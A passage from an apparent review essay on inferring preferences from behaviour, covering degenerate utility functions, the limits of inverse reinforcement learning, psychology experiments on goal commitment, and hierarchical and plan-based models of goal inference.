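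The indicator utility, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call degenerate, even fits the purchases better than a plain preference for apples does. The plain preference leaves the two oranges unexplained, so the learner has to attribute them to noise or suppose that the shopper had had enough apples. The degenerate function accounts for every purchase but, as with Mara's four evenings, predicts nothing new. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Markovian rewards already have a version of this problem, and that dropping the Markov requirement makes it worse.

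### One month out of a billion

Suppose Mara has thirty free evenings instead of four. We see only one of the 2³⁰ ways she could spend the month. If she maximizes a trajectory utility, that month scores at least as high as every other month open to her. This gives us more than a billion inequalities, but they all compare the month she chose with another, so we don't learn how she ranks the other months against each other. If a sprained wrist had ruled out the month she chose, we could not infer from this which month she would have chosen instead.

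Her policy must now specify 2³⁰ − 1 choices, up from 15 for four evenings. We observe thirty of them during the month, or about one in 36 million.

Now suppose a learner begins with an even prior, which gives every deterministic policy the same probability. Let h be any history that hasn't occurred. Each policy that fits the data and chooses the cello at h has a twin that chooses Portuguese at h and is otherwise identical. The twin fits the data equally well, so the two groups are the same size and

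P(cello at h | data) = 1/2

The same is true of tomorrow evening. After 29 evenings of cello, the learner has never seen a choice made after that exact history, so it still gives even odds for the thirtieth. Every policy has its own indicator utility, so a learner who spreads probability evenly over indicator utilities also gives even odds.

A learner can do better with only a little structure in its prior. Suppose it gives 1 per cent of the prior to "always the cello" and spreads the rest evenly over all policies. Ten evenings of cello rule out all but one in 1,024 of the other policies, and "always the cello" rises to about 91 per cent. But if another 1 per cent had gone to "ten evenings of cello, then Portuguese", that policy would have risen just as fast, and the learner would be back at even odds for the eleventh evening. Evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only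 if they make different predictions about that evidence, so everything the learner believes about unvisited histories comes from the prior.

### What structure makes possible

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour make useful predictions because they restrict what utility may depend on. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work in econometrics and machine learning that mostly uses rewards that depend on only the current state and action. In one example, Gillingham and colleagues wanted to predict how Danes would respond to lower taxes on new cars. The tax had always been high, so there was no data on behaviour under lower rates. The researchers estimated preferences from how people bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted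 a model of drivers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even in these restricted models, expert behaviour determines a reward function only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. Suppose a learner adds 5 to Mara's reward for walking into the music room and subtracts 5 for walking out. Her total for the evening doesn't change, so neither does her behaviour. But if somebody locks the room, the learner may predict that Mara will keep trying the door, because the model still gives her 5 for trying and never subtracts it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for more general states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value in situations the person's behaviour never reaches.

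In principle, noisy behaviour could reveal a trajectory utility too. If Mara chose whole months according to the Boltzmann model, then for any two months ξ and ξ′

U(ξ) − U(ξ′) = (1/β) × ln[P(ξ) / P(ξ′)]

so a learner could read the differences in utility, up to the scale β, from how often she chose each month. But merely observing as many months as there are sequences would take about 89 million years, and Mara would have to begin each month with no memory of the ones before.

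### Wants and biases

Suppose the learner somehow knew what Mara would do after every possible history. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this would still not settle what she wants. They split a policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases:

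p(R) = π

For every reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. Three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function are very simple, so preferring the simplest pair may not rule them out.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action π names, 0 for others | She wants only to do what she does |
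| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action π names, 0 for others | She dislikes everything she does |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, a few extra lines turn a program for π into a program for any of the three pairs. Any pair that explains Mara's behaviour is enough to compute π, so no such pair can have a much shorter program than these three.

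A fourth construction is more worrying. It reverses the sign of every reward in any sensible pair and has the planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest. With a switching cost of 5, the reversed utility function gives CCCC −12, CCPP −9, CCCP −8 and CCPC −3, so if Mara always picks the week with the lowest total, she still picks CCCC. The two accounts predict the same choices in every case and differ in length by only a couple of minus signs. But an assistant that believed the reversed account and tried to get her what she wanted would arrange CCPC, the worst week by the original function.

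Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include details such as how far irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is weaker, because people behave in complicated ways and any program that reproduces their behaviour will be long. If the behaviour comes from wants and biases, a program that represents them might be the shortest available, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. But that wouldn't rule out the reversed pair, which is about as short as the sensible one whether or not the conjecture is true.

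Later work has mostly added assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's biases and rewards together. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small grids, some short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning. They then scored each method by how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would get if it pursued the rewards the method had inferred.

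| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last method was nearly useless for finding out what the agents wanted, but it predicted their behaviour well. On grids with new walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimality. So a model can predict someone well, even in somewhat new surroundings, and still be a very poor guide to helping them.

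Shah and colleagues are cautious about their successes. The network was an imperfect planner, and an exact planner with the right assumptions reached 98.1 per cent for an optimal agent. They also used simulated agents because they needed to know the true rewards. The methods that worked assumed either that the agent was fairly good at maximising its reward or that the learner already knew the reward in some tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone cannot supply them.

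### Predicting an agent somewhere new

An observer may not need to know exactly what an agent wants if its past behaviour is enough to predict its next choice. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far such predictions can go for AI systems. Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

- the agent maximizes expected utility according to some causal model of the world;
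- that model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where we observed the agent;
- we can see the utility it obtains there.

We don't know what an AI's causal model implies about other settings. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40 per cent of the patients in its data have blood pressure at level z. Doctors now want to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at z. Under one causal model, treatment 1 would succeed for 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, while under another the figures would be 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0. The two models agree on all the existing data but lead to different choices of treatment.

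Write P₁ for probabilities when the AI gives treatment 1, and P₀ for probabilities when it gives treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in the AI's own estimation, the advantage of treatment 1 is at least

P₁(z and success) + P₀(z and failure) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

A similar calculation shows that it is at most 0.8. Without any data it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the observations narrow the range, but not enough to rule out either treatment. To rule one out, the two probabilities in the formula must add up to more than 1. Neither can exceed the share of patients already at z, so this can happen here only if that share is more than half. If no patients were already at z, the data would not narrow the range at all.

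Seeing the agent in several settings narrows the range. If the agent knows that something has changed but neither it nor we know how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Nor does it if we can't see the agent's utility and assume nothing about it. In the medical example, suppose at least 90 per cent of recorded successes are also successes by the AI's own standard. The lower bound then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we assume no connection between the record and that standard, it falls to −1.

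These are worst-case limits, and an observer with good reasons to favour one causal model could do better. But someone who allows Mara any trajectory utility starts with even less information than Bellot and colleagues assume, because they can measure the AI's success, while we can't see how much Mara values a month of cello.

### Utilities that nobody could maximize

We might exclude some trajectory utilities because no person could act on them. Suppose Mara cares only about whether she gets through the month without missing a practice. Each evening she has to book one of two rooms, and there are several possible strikes, each of which would close certain rooms on certain evenings. To maximize her chance of a perfect month, she should choose rooms that are vulnerable to the same strikes, so the best room for Tuesday depends on what she books for all the other evenings. There are over a billion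 ways to book the month. If she valued each evening separately, she could book the more reliable room each time.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves a general result of this kind. A way of choosing counts as tractable if a computer could carry it out in a time that grows no faster than some power of the length of the description of the options. If a utility function treats several risky choices symmetrically, maximizing its expected value is intractable unless the function is a sum of separate scores:

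u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Without symmetry, a tractable function can include some links between choices. For instance, someone can work out how much sunscreen and how many winter coats to buy for each place she might live, then choose the place. The proofs rely on widely accepted conjectures in computer science, such as P ≠ NP.

This excludes many trajectory utilities as descriptions of how people choose across all the risks they might face, but it leaves the degenerate ones available as explanations of what they did. Camara points out that tractability puts no restriction on a choice from a single fixed menu, because an algorithm can store the answer. When Mara can choose each evening's subject freely, she can maximize the indicator utility for her actual month without calculation, by repeating the month. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) reached a similar conclusion about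 ordinary shopping in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*. If some utility function fits a set of purchases, so does one that is easy to maximize.

Camara's results also make it harder to infer people's utility functions from their behaviour. For many aims, no tractable method of choosing that satisfies the expected utility axioms can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best possible result. Some rules of thumb can guarantee this, but they violate the axioms. A sensible person with such an aim might therefore use a rule of thumb, and a learner who assumed that she was maximizing a utility function would misinterpret her choices.

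### Plans face the same arithmetic

A defender of trajectory utility can reply that none of this favours plans. If a plan may specify any choice after any history, there are as many plans as policies, and an even prior over plans also leaves the odds of each choice at 50:50 after every unvisited history. The shopper might have planned to buy exactly ten apples and two oranges. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal also works on goals, since we could say that Mara's goal is to avoid learning the cello and that she is extremely bad at achieving it.

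Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede the general point. They think any representation of preferences has to balance expressiveness against structure and tractability. A complete list of comparisons between histories could express almost anything, but would take up a huge amount of space and give little guidance in new situations. In their view, reward and utility functions have been useful in practice partly because people design them to be compact, and any replacement should be compact too.

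The defender can also copy a plan theorist's predictions exactly. Suppose the plan theorist considers only 31 plans for Mara's month. In each, she plays the cello for the first k evenings and then studies Portuguese, where k ranges from 0 to 30. If all the plans are equally likely at the start, 21 of them are consistent with ten evenings of cello, and 20 of those include cello on the eleventh. The plan theorist therefore gives cello on the eleventh evening a probability of about 95 per cent. The defender can make the same prediction by assigning the same probabilities to the 31 corresponding indicator utilities.

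But the defender needed the plan theorist's list. The list seems reasonable because we know that people take things up, keep at them for a while and stop. The idea of a function over histories gives no reason to prefer those 31 candidates to any other 31. So the case for plans has to be that thinking in terms of them leads to better priors, not that they escape the counting argument. Researchers can test whether the priors are better by comparing predictions.

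### Priors based on limited computation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the limits of human thought. On the "resource-rational" view, people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, and many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A learner can build this into the prior by giving less probability to explanations that require a person to compute for a long time or keep track of complicated representations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this "may avoid" the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

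A simplicity prior does help against memorized sequences. If Mara's month is an irregular mixture of cello and Portuguese, an indicator utility has to store thirty choices. A prior that halves the probability for each stored choice gives it a weight of about one in a billion, so a short rule that fits almost as well will soon become more probable. The prior helps less when the month is all cello, because "1 for cello every evening, otherwise 0" is also a short rule.

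Limits on computation don't remove the other degenerate explanations either. Armstrong and Mindermann considered penalties for running time and found that the No Free Lunch result still holds. A planner that follows π regardless of the reward takes no longer to run than π itself, and searching for the worst week takes Mara exactly as much work as searching for the best.

We can exclude the reversed Mara by assuming that Mara is rational, in the sense that she uses her limited time to get what she wants and not what she wants least. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend it openly. They want to make sense of people as rational creatures, allow for their mistakes, and give more weight to choices made after longer thought. This seems reasonable, and people assume it about each other all the time. But it still allows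 a Mara who wants only to do what she does. She succeeds completely without deliberating, so nobody could be more resource-rational. To exclude her, the learner also needs a view about what people are likely to want.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether researchers might, in theory, work out how people plan by showing that our biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The objection has less force against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who propose including the effort of computation directly in models of particular decisions. Someone modelling Mara's month needs to know roughly how much effort it takes to rearrange plans, but not why humans evolved to dislike doing it.

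A prior about computation helps with commitments mainly because it makes evidence about thinking relevant. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player, Alice, calls when she could fold. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, but if we could see the procedure she followed, we might find out whether she judged her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if we can tell what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is much harder with a brain than with a computer program. Response time is easier to observe. If Mara turned down the tutor within a second, she probably didn't compare the two subjects afresh, whereas an hour of hesitation would suggest that she did.

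## Do people commit to goals in ways a step-by-step reward model misses?

An observer can't see how much Mara values an evening of cello. Psychologists can partly avoid this problem by inventing a game and setting the rewards themselves. They can then work out what someone who cared only about those rewards would do, and check whether people do it.

### Two restaurants on a grid

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had 50 students at Zhejiang University use the arrow keys to steer a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid. Two restaurants were equally far from the start, between 8 and 12 steps away. The researchers told the students to reach either one as fast as possible in the fewest steps, offered a bonus for efficiency, and warned that each step carried a 10 per cent chance of a random drift into a neighbouring square. The instructions did not mention intentions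 or commitment.

In the first nine rounds, the drifts were random. In the tenth, the program waited until the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed the character one square in the opposite direction. For example, if both restaurants had been 6 steps away, the player was now 7 steps from the one they had been heading for and 5 from the other. Anyone who only wanted to finish quickly should have changed course, but 35 of the 50 players kept going to their original restaurant. None of them suspected that the last drift was deliberate.

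For comparison, Cheng and colleagues ran a simulated agent with a Markovian reward and a little noise in its actions. An earlier conference version, also called *Intention beyond Desire*, defines conflicting desires as a reward function that is positive in more than one state, here the two restaurants. In 50 runs, the agent never continued to its original restaurant.

Some of the random drifts left the two restaurants equally far away. People then kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the agent in 26 of 52. These ties are useful because keeping to the first choice takes no more steps than switching. More noise would make the agent's moves more erratic, but would not bias them toward the restaurant it had been heading for.

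People who took longer to reveal which goal they were heading for were more likely to stick with that goal. Each extra step before they revealed it multiplied the odds of persisting by about 1.2, which fits the idea that commitment takes time to form.

### Closing off the alternative

In a second experiment, 20 students played on maps with barriers. At certain forks, they could choose between two equally short paths, one leading to a single restaurant and the other leaving both within reach. The simulated agent had no preference between the paths. Students who reached the fork after two moves took the single-restaurant path about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent after four moves and 80 per cent after six. Cheng and colleagues call this self-binding, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens' song.

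In an online replication, players took the closed path 64 per cent of the time when they reached the fork after four moves, but only 34 per cent of the time when they met it at the start. Players who met it at the start apparently wanted to keep both restaurants available until they had made up their minds. When the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths stayed open, players showed no reliable preference in either case. The barrier layout was the same, so it can't explain the effect.

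A penalty for switching reproduces persistence more easily than it reproduces self-binding. A player who loses points for changing restaurants can take the path that lets her change and then stay with her first choice. The path that prevents changing helps her only if she expects to make a mistake or give in to temptation later, so a model would have to represent how she expects herself to behave.

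A third game resembled Pac-Man, with two dots always on the screen. Whenever the player ate one, a new dot appeared somewhere else. When the old dot and the new one were equally far away, the 20 players went for the old one about 57 per cent of the time. They also set off sooner towards old dots, after 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for new ones. Cheng and colleagues call this a "temporal leap", because players seemed to have settled on their next target before reaching the current one.

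A switching cost based only on the player's last few moves would not produce this bias, since those moves were towards the dot she had just eaten. The cost would have to apply to departures from a plan she had not begun to carry out. The bias could also arise because the old dot had been on the screen for longer, giving players more time to find a route to it. It was also fairly weak. When the old dot was five steps further away than the new one, players chose it only 17 per cent of the time, though they chose the new dot only 4 per cent of the time when it was five steps further away than the old one.

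### When someone else is there

In a follow-up, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the restaurant game with 50 students in each of four settings. In one, students played alone. In two others, they saw a second character on the grid and believed another participant controlled it, though in one of these it was a reward-maximizing program. In the last, a person sat behind the player and read a book.

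| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant after the planted drift | Average extra steps in that round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56% | 1.24 |
| Beside a program | 88% | 1.88 |
| Beside another student | 92% | 2.48 |
| With someone reading in the room | 86% | 1.88 |

Sharing the grid with another character therefore made people more persistent and less efficient. They also tended to choose a different restaurant from the other character, in 70 per cent of rounds with the program and 66 per cent with another student, although the instructions said that choosing the same one did not matter. They seemed to treat a restaurant as taken once the other character had headed for it.

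Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment has social roots. People who stick to their goals are easier to predict, and so easier to work with, and perhaps we keep up the habit when nobody needs to predict us. The evidence that a silent reader has an effect is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers ran the four settings as separate experiments, and the solo figure of 56 per cent was lower than the 70 per cent in the original study. Measured from 70 per cent, the rise to 86 per cent is 16 points instead of 30.

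Even 56 per cent is too high for careless play to explain, because the students who played alone ended up at the worse restaurant only 1.8 per cent of the time in the first nine rounds.

### Sunk costs

The sunk-cost effect, the familiar explanation for this kind of stubbornness, fits the restaurant game badly. In that effect, people persist because of time, money or effort they have already spent. But every step before the planted drift, except the last, had brought the player equally close to both restaurants, and the drift undid that last step, so changing course would have wasted nothing.

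Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, removed the investment. They showed adults four stories, each with two characters in trouble, such as hungry kittens and lost kittens. Helping one of the two always took more work, for example 20 clicks instead of 5. People who knew this before choosing picked the harder task in an average of 1.14 of the four stories. Others learned only after choosing that they had picked the harder task, and were then allowed to switch. They kept their choice in an average of 2.89 of the four stories, although they had not yet done any work. Children aged four to six, who had to copy simple or complicated drawings, had almost the same averages, 1.14 and 2.81.

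Chu and Schulz propose that a goal is rewarding as soon as we adopt it, because it tells us what to think about and what to do next. To test this, they told some adults that the characters they had chosen to help had already received help. These adults stuck with the harder task in an average of 0.85 out of two stories, compared with 1.41 when the characters still needed help. Since changing plans took the same effort in both cases, Chu and Schulz conclude that people persisted because they valued the goal.

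But a fixed switching cost predicts the same drop. Suppose helping is worth 10, each click subtracts 0.1 and switching subtracts 3. Someone who stays with the lost kittens gets 10 − 2 = 8, and someone who switches gets 10 − 0.5 − 3 = 6.5, so staying is better. If the lost kittens have already been helped, staying is worth −2 and switching is still worth 6.5. The experiment does show that people aren't just repeating their last answer. Chu and Schulz call the work preliminary and note that people may feel a loyalty to a kitten that they would not feel to a less touching goal.

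In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) studied people who had already made progress towards a goal and could keep that progress if they switched to another. Players collected sets of seven tokens and scored only for complete sets. Suppose a player has five cat tokens, with a 20 per cent chance of another on each try, and no hat tokens, with an 80 per cent chance on each try. Finishing the cats should take 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 tries, and collecting all the hats 7 ÷ 0.8 = 8.75. She would score sooner by collecting hats, and could return to the cats later. In such cases, players favoured the set with the most progress too strongly. Since switching didn't erase their progress, the fear of losing earlier work can't be the whole explanation either. Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the bias with a model in which past progress gives a goal "momentum", a value that carries over into later choices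 even after progress has slowed.

### Losing sight of the alternatives

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied how people's attention changes as they pursue a goal. Thirty people played a fishing game in a brain scanner. On each turn they could add crab, octopus or fish to a net, and each full net earned them 25 pence. A net could hold only one kind of catch, so anyone who switched had to empty it first. The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped or collapsed.

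Switching meant losing the catch, so it was often right to persist. The researchers therefore compared people with a model that simulated how the offers might develop and chose the catch likely to fill the net soonest. This model described people's choices better than simpler rules did, but people still persisted for longer than the model did, and this difference grew as the net filled.

In a later session outside the scanner, players also had to remember where symbols for the three animals had flashed on the screen. They were faster and more accurate with the animal they were currently collecting, even though the memory test had no effect on the fishing. Players with a larger difference in accuracy tended to be more stubborn fishers (correlation 0.50).

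In the scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low down in the middle of the frontal lobes, followed progress towards a full net between decisions, and did so more strongly in people who over-persisted. Holton and colleagues then gave the game to patients with brain damage (26 according to the abstract, 23 in the main analysis). Only four had damage at the spot identified in the scans, and they over-persisted less than the other patients and less than healthy people of the same age. A separate search of the patients' brains found an overlapping region that was damaged in five of them. Those five needed 0.76 fewer turns to fill a net than the other patients, but were not significantly faster than the healthy group. These results suggest that the region helps cause over-persistence, though they come from only four or five patients.

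### Three uses for a stubborn goal

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a review of this research by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, argues that persistence which looks foolish in a laboratory may serve people well elsewhere. It suggests that stable goals save thought, protect people from temptation and motivate them. A step-by-step reward model can reproduce part of each benefit by including a penalty for switching goals.

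Commitment most resembles a penalty for switching when it saves thought. If you decide in the morning to cook lasagne, you don't have to consider every other recipe at the supermarket, and changing your mind would mean planning again. A model could represent the effort of replanning as a penalty for switching. But Holton and colleagues point out that people are often flexible about means while being rigid about the goal. When the local shop has no lasagne sheets, someone may drive across town for them instead of making a curry. Finding another shop may take as much thought as finding another recipe, so the model has to penalise changing the dinner but not the shop. To do that, it has to represent which of the two is the goal.

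Cheng and colleagues doubt that saving thought explains all of their results. Planning a new route across an empty grid takes almost no effort, and noticing that one path is closed and the other open probably takes more effort than picking one at random. One reply is that people develop a habit of not reconsidering when they face hard problems, and then apply it to easy ones. We would expect this on Bratman's account, in which people rely on habits about when to reconsider.

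A person may sensibly plan to cook lasagne and then want a takeaway when she walks past the shop that evening, because small rewards become more attractive when they are close. Shielding could help by making her less likely to notice the shop while she has a goal. A switching cost would also get her home if the temptation was small. But with a switching cost of 5, she would give in to any meal worth 6 more than the lasagne, whereas if she didn't notice the shop, she might miss a meal worth 50 more.

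The fishing game provides some evidence for a filter of this kind. With a switching cost k, a player stays when

V(current) + k > V(alternative)

A fall of 3 in the current catch should then have the same effect as a rise of 3 in the alternative, even if k grows as the net fills. But as players got closer to a full net, rises in the alternatives lost more of their influence than falls in the current catch did. To reproduce this, we would have to shrink the value of the alternatives as the player progresses, which amounts to modelling her attention.

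The third function is motivation. A child may spend half an hour building a tower and knock it down as soon as the last block is in place. Holton and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick: people take up a sport for exercise or company but want to win once the game has started. Exercise and company are too vague to guide a player in where to kick the ball, and the goal of winning gives her something definite to aim at.

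Holton and colleagues describe this as a bonus for actions that serve the chosen goal. In a single choice, a bonus for staying has the same effect as a penalty for leaving, but over several choices the two can differ. With a bonus of 2 for each evening of cello, Mara would refuse the tutor however many evenings remained, but with a single penalty of 5 for switching, she would accept if eight evenings remained.

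### What the restaurant game refutes

Cheng and colleagues tested a specific rival model, in which the state was the character's position and the reward came from reaching either restaurant in few steps. It predicted that players would change course after the planted drift. Most didn't, so the model is wrong about those players. Researchers often use the same kind of model to infer people's goals from their movements, so the result also matters outside the laboratory.

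The results don't rule out every Markovian reward. Suppose the state also records which restaurant the player first headed for, and going to the other one carries a penalty equal to three extra steps. The agent then persists after the planted drift, since changing course would save only two steps, and it favours its first choice in a tie. It still has no reason to take the closed path at a fork, but a designer could add a reward for that.

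A trajectory utility needs no such repairs. The indicator utility for each player's key presses fits all the results, and one would have fitted just as well if all 50 players had turned round, so the experiment could neither refute nor support the claim that players maximize some trajectory utility. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, started from the idea that intentions resist reconsideration, and predicted a bias towards the original restaurant that might have failed to appear. They did not predict how large it would be. (Whether models with goals and plans also make more accurate numerical predictions is a separate question.)

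The data don't fully support their conclusion that intention is a distinct mental state. Sinhababu, who explains intentions through desires, beliefs and attention, could say that heading for a restaurant makes it more vivid and so strengthens the desire to reach it. The results of the memory test in the fishing game fit that account rather well.

### Mistake or preference?

Persistence was a mistake by the rules of these games, since players were told to be fast and were slower than they could have been. But the rules cover only what the experimenter rewarded, and the players may have cared about other things too. In the restaurant game, persisting took only two extra key presses, and a player might reasonably think that finishing what she had started was worth that. This is harder to argue for the fishing game, where over-persisting meant fewer full nets and less money.

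The argument that stable goals are useful in everyday life supports only a general habit of keeping to them, and someone can be glad to have that habit while wishing it had not served them badly on a particular occasion. Goals that supply their own motivation can go wrong too. Holton and colleagues note that people may keep pursuing a goal after it has stopped serving the values that led them to adopt it, as when a footballer keeps playing to win though she no longer gets any fun or exercise from the match. The effect of company is also ambiguous, since people might persist more in front of others because they think steadfastness is admirable, or only because they don't want to look indecisive.

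A better test is the effortless comparison that distinguished the finisher from the economizer. Chu and Schulz came close to running this test. They told people that the task they had chosen was the harder one, showed them the easier one and asked whether they would like to switch. Most of the time people said no. They can't have overlooked the other option, although some may have felt that the polite answer was to carry on. The fishers, however, attended less and less to the other catches as their nets filled up. Many might have been glad to switch if told that octopus had become plentiful and would fill the net sooner.

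## How do models that represent plans and goals work?

To make a reward model persist in the restaurant game, we had to add a record of which restaurant the player first headed for. Some models of behaviour include such a record from the start. Hierarchical models treat people as choosing between skills that take many steps. Inverse planning treats them as searching for a way to reach a goal. Other researchers write the goal as a logical formula, a state machine or a computer program.

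### Choosing between skills

Hierarchical models call these skills options. An option has three parts:

- the situations in which a person can start it;
- a policy to follow while it lasts;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that it ends in each situation.

"Cello all week" could be an option that Mara can start only on the first evening and that ends after the fourth. An ordinary action is an option that ends after one step.

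*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses options to infer what people want. In its example, someone who needs to cross a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi, because both have worked before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster but may not occur to her. A learning algorithm that assumes she considered every way to cross the city could conclude that she likes riding in taxis.

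In their model, people choose between options according to the Boltzmann rule. If θ is a reward function, the probability of starting options o₁, o₂, … in situations s₁, s₂, … is a product with one factor for each choice:

P(o₁, o₂, … | θ) = Πₖ [exp(β Q(sₖ, oₖ)) / Σₒ exp(β Q(sₖ, o))]

Here Q(s, o) is the total reward the person can expect after starting option o in situation s, if she goes on choosing in the same noisy way. An observer sees her actions but not her options, and so has to add up all the option sequences that could have produced those actions:

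P(actions | θ) = Σᵢ P(actions | sequence i) × P(sequence i | θ)

Multiplying this by the prior probability of θ and rescaling so the results add up to 1 gives the probability of each reward function.

Suppose β = 1 and, on the first evening, Mara can choose one evening of cello, one evening of Portuguese or "cello all week". She doesn't know about the tutor yet, so all three look equally good to her. She can arrive at CCCC in two ways.

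| What Mara did | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "cello all week" on the first evening | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Chose the cello afresh every evening | 1/3 × 1/2 × 0.27 × 0.27 | 0.012 |

The total is 0.345, compared with 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.018, without the longer option. Adding one option therefore makes her week about 19 times as probable without changing any of her step values, and the observer can be 97 per cent sure that she chose the whole week at once. The tutor didn't tempt her because she had no choice to make on the third evening. She would be more flexible if the option also ended whenever a lesson worth more than 5 became available, a stopping rule that would work much like Bratman's filter override.

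This result depends on which options we listed. If we had listed every possible four-evening sequence, the model would have favoured none of them. Cundy and Filan's main example is a taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. She loses one point for every move, except when she enters one of up to five free squares, which the observer has to identify. She may know the way to her workplace, which is next to one of the pick-up points, and so go to the workplace first even when it is a detour. An observer who knows about this habit needn't infer that the squares along the detour are free. When the observer doesn't know the driver's skills, Cundy and Filan average over possible sets of skills, but they limit each set to three, each a route to one of 16 likely squares.

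Even when the list is known, the sum can have very many terms. If there are m landmarks and an option leads to each of them from n other places, up to nᵐ option sequences may fit the same actions. With ten places and five landmarks, that is up to 100,000 sequences.

### Planning part of the way

People also make plans that fail. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that thinks ahead only so far:

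1. The agent has a goal g. The observer starts with a prior probability P(g) for each possible goal.
2. If the agent's plan has run out, or if it finds itself in a situation the plan did not anticipate, it draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it can explore in its head.
3. It searches for a route to the goal until it finds one or uses up the budget, then adopts a route to a promising state it has found.
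4. It follows this partial plan without further thought until step 2 applies again.

The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* gives each state s the score

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c(s) is the cost of reaching s and h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version chooses each state with a probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ). If two states score 10 and 12, it picks the better one 88 per cent of the time when γ = 1 and almost always when γ = 0.1. With the settings that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for most of their simulated agents, the budget averages 38 states.

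An observer who can see every state and action updates on them as follows, where pₜ is the agent's plan at step t:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Σ Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ) × P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g)

The sum covers every series of plans the agent might have had, which is too many to calculate, so the algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a sample of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what the agent did. It extends a plan only when that plan has run out. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it replaces those with little weight and tries new candidates, such as goals close to where the agent is now.

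In one example, an agent in a maze wants a red, yellow or blue gem. Locked doors block the way, and each key opens only one door. The agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and unlocks the first door on the way to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can't reach the blue gem. The algorithm treats all three gems as possible goals when the agent takes the key, drops red as a possible goal when the agent passes the red gem's door, and settles on blue when the agent unlocks the door toward the blue gem.

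Some invented probabilities show why. Suppose the three gems are equally likely at first.

| Goal | Passes the red gem's door | Opens the first door to the blue gem, if search is limited | Opens the first door to the blue gem, if planning is nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Blue | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

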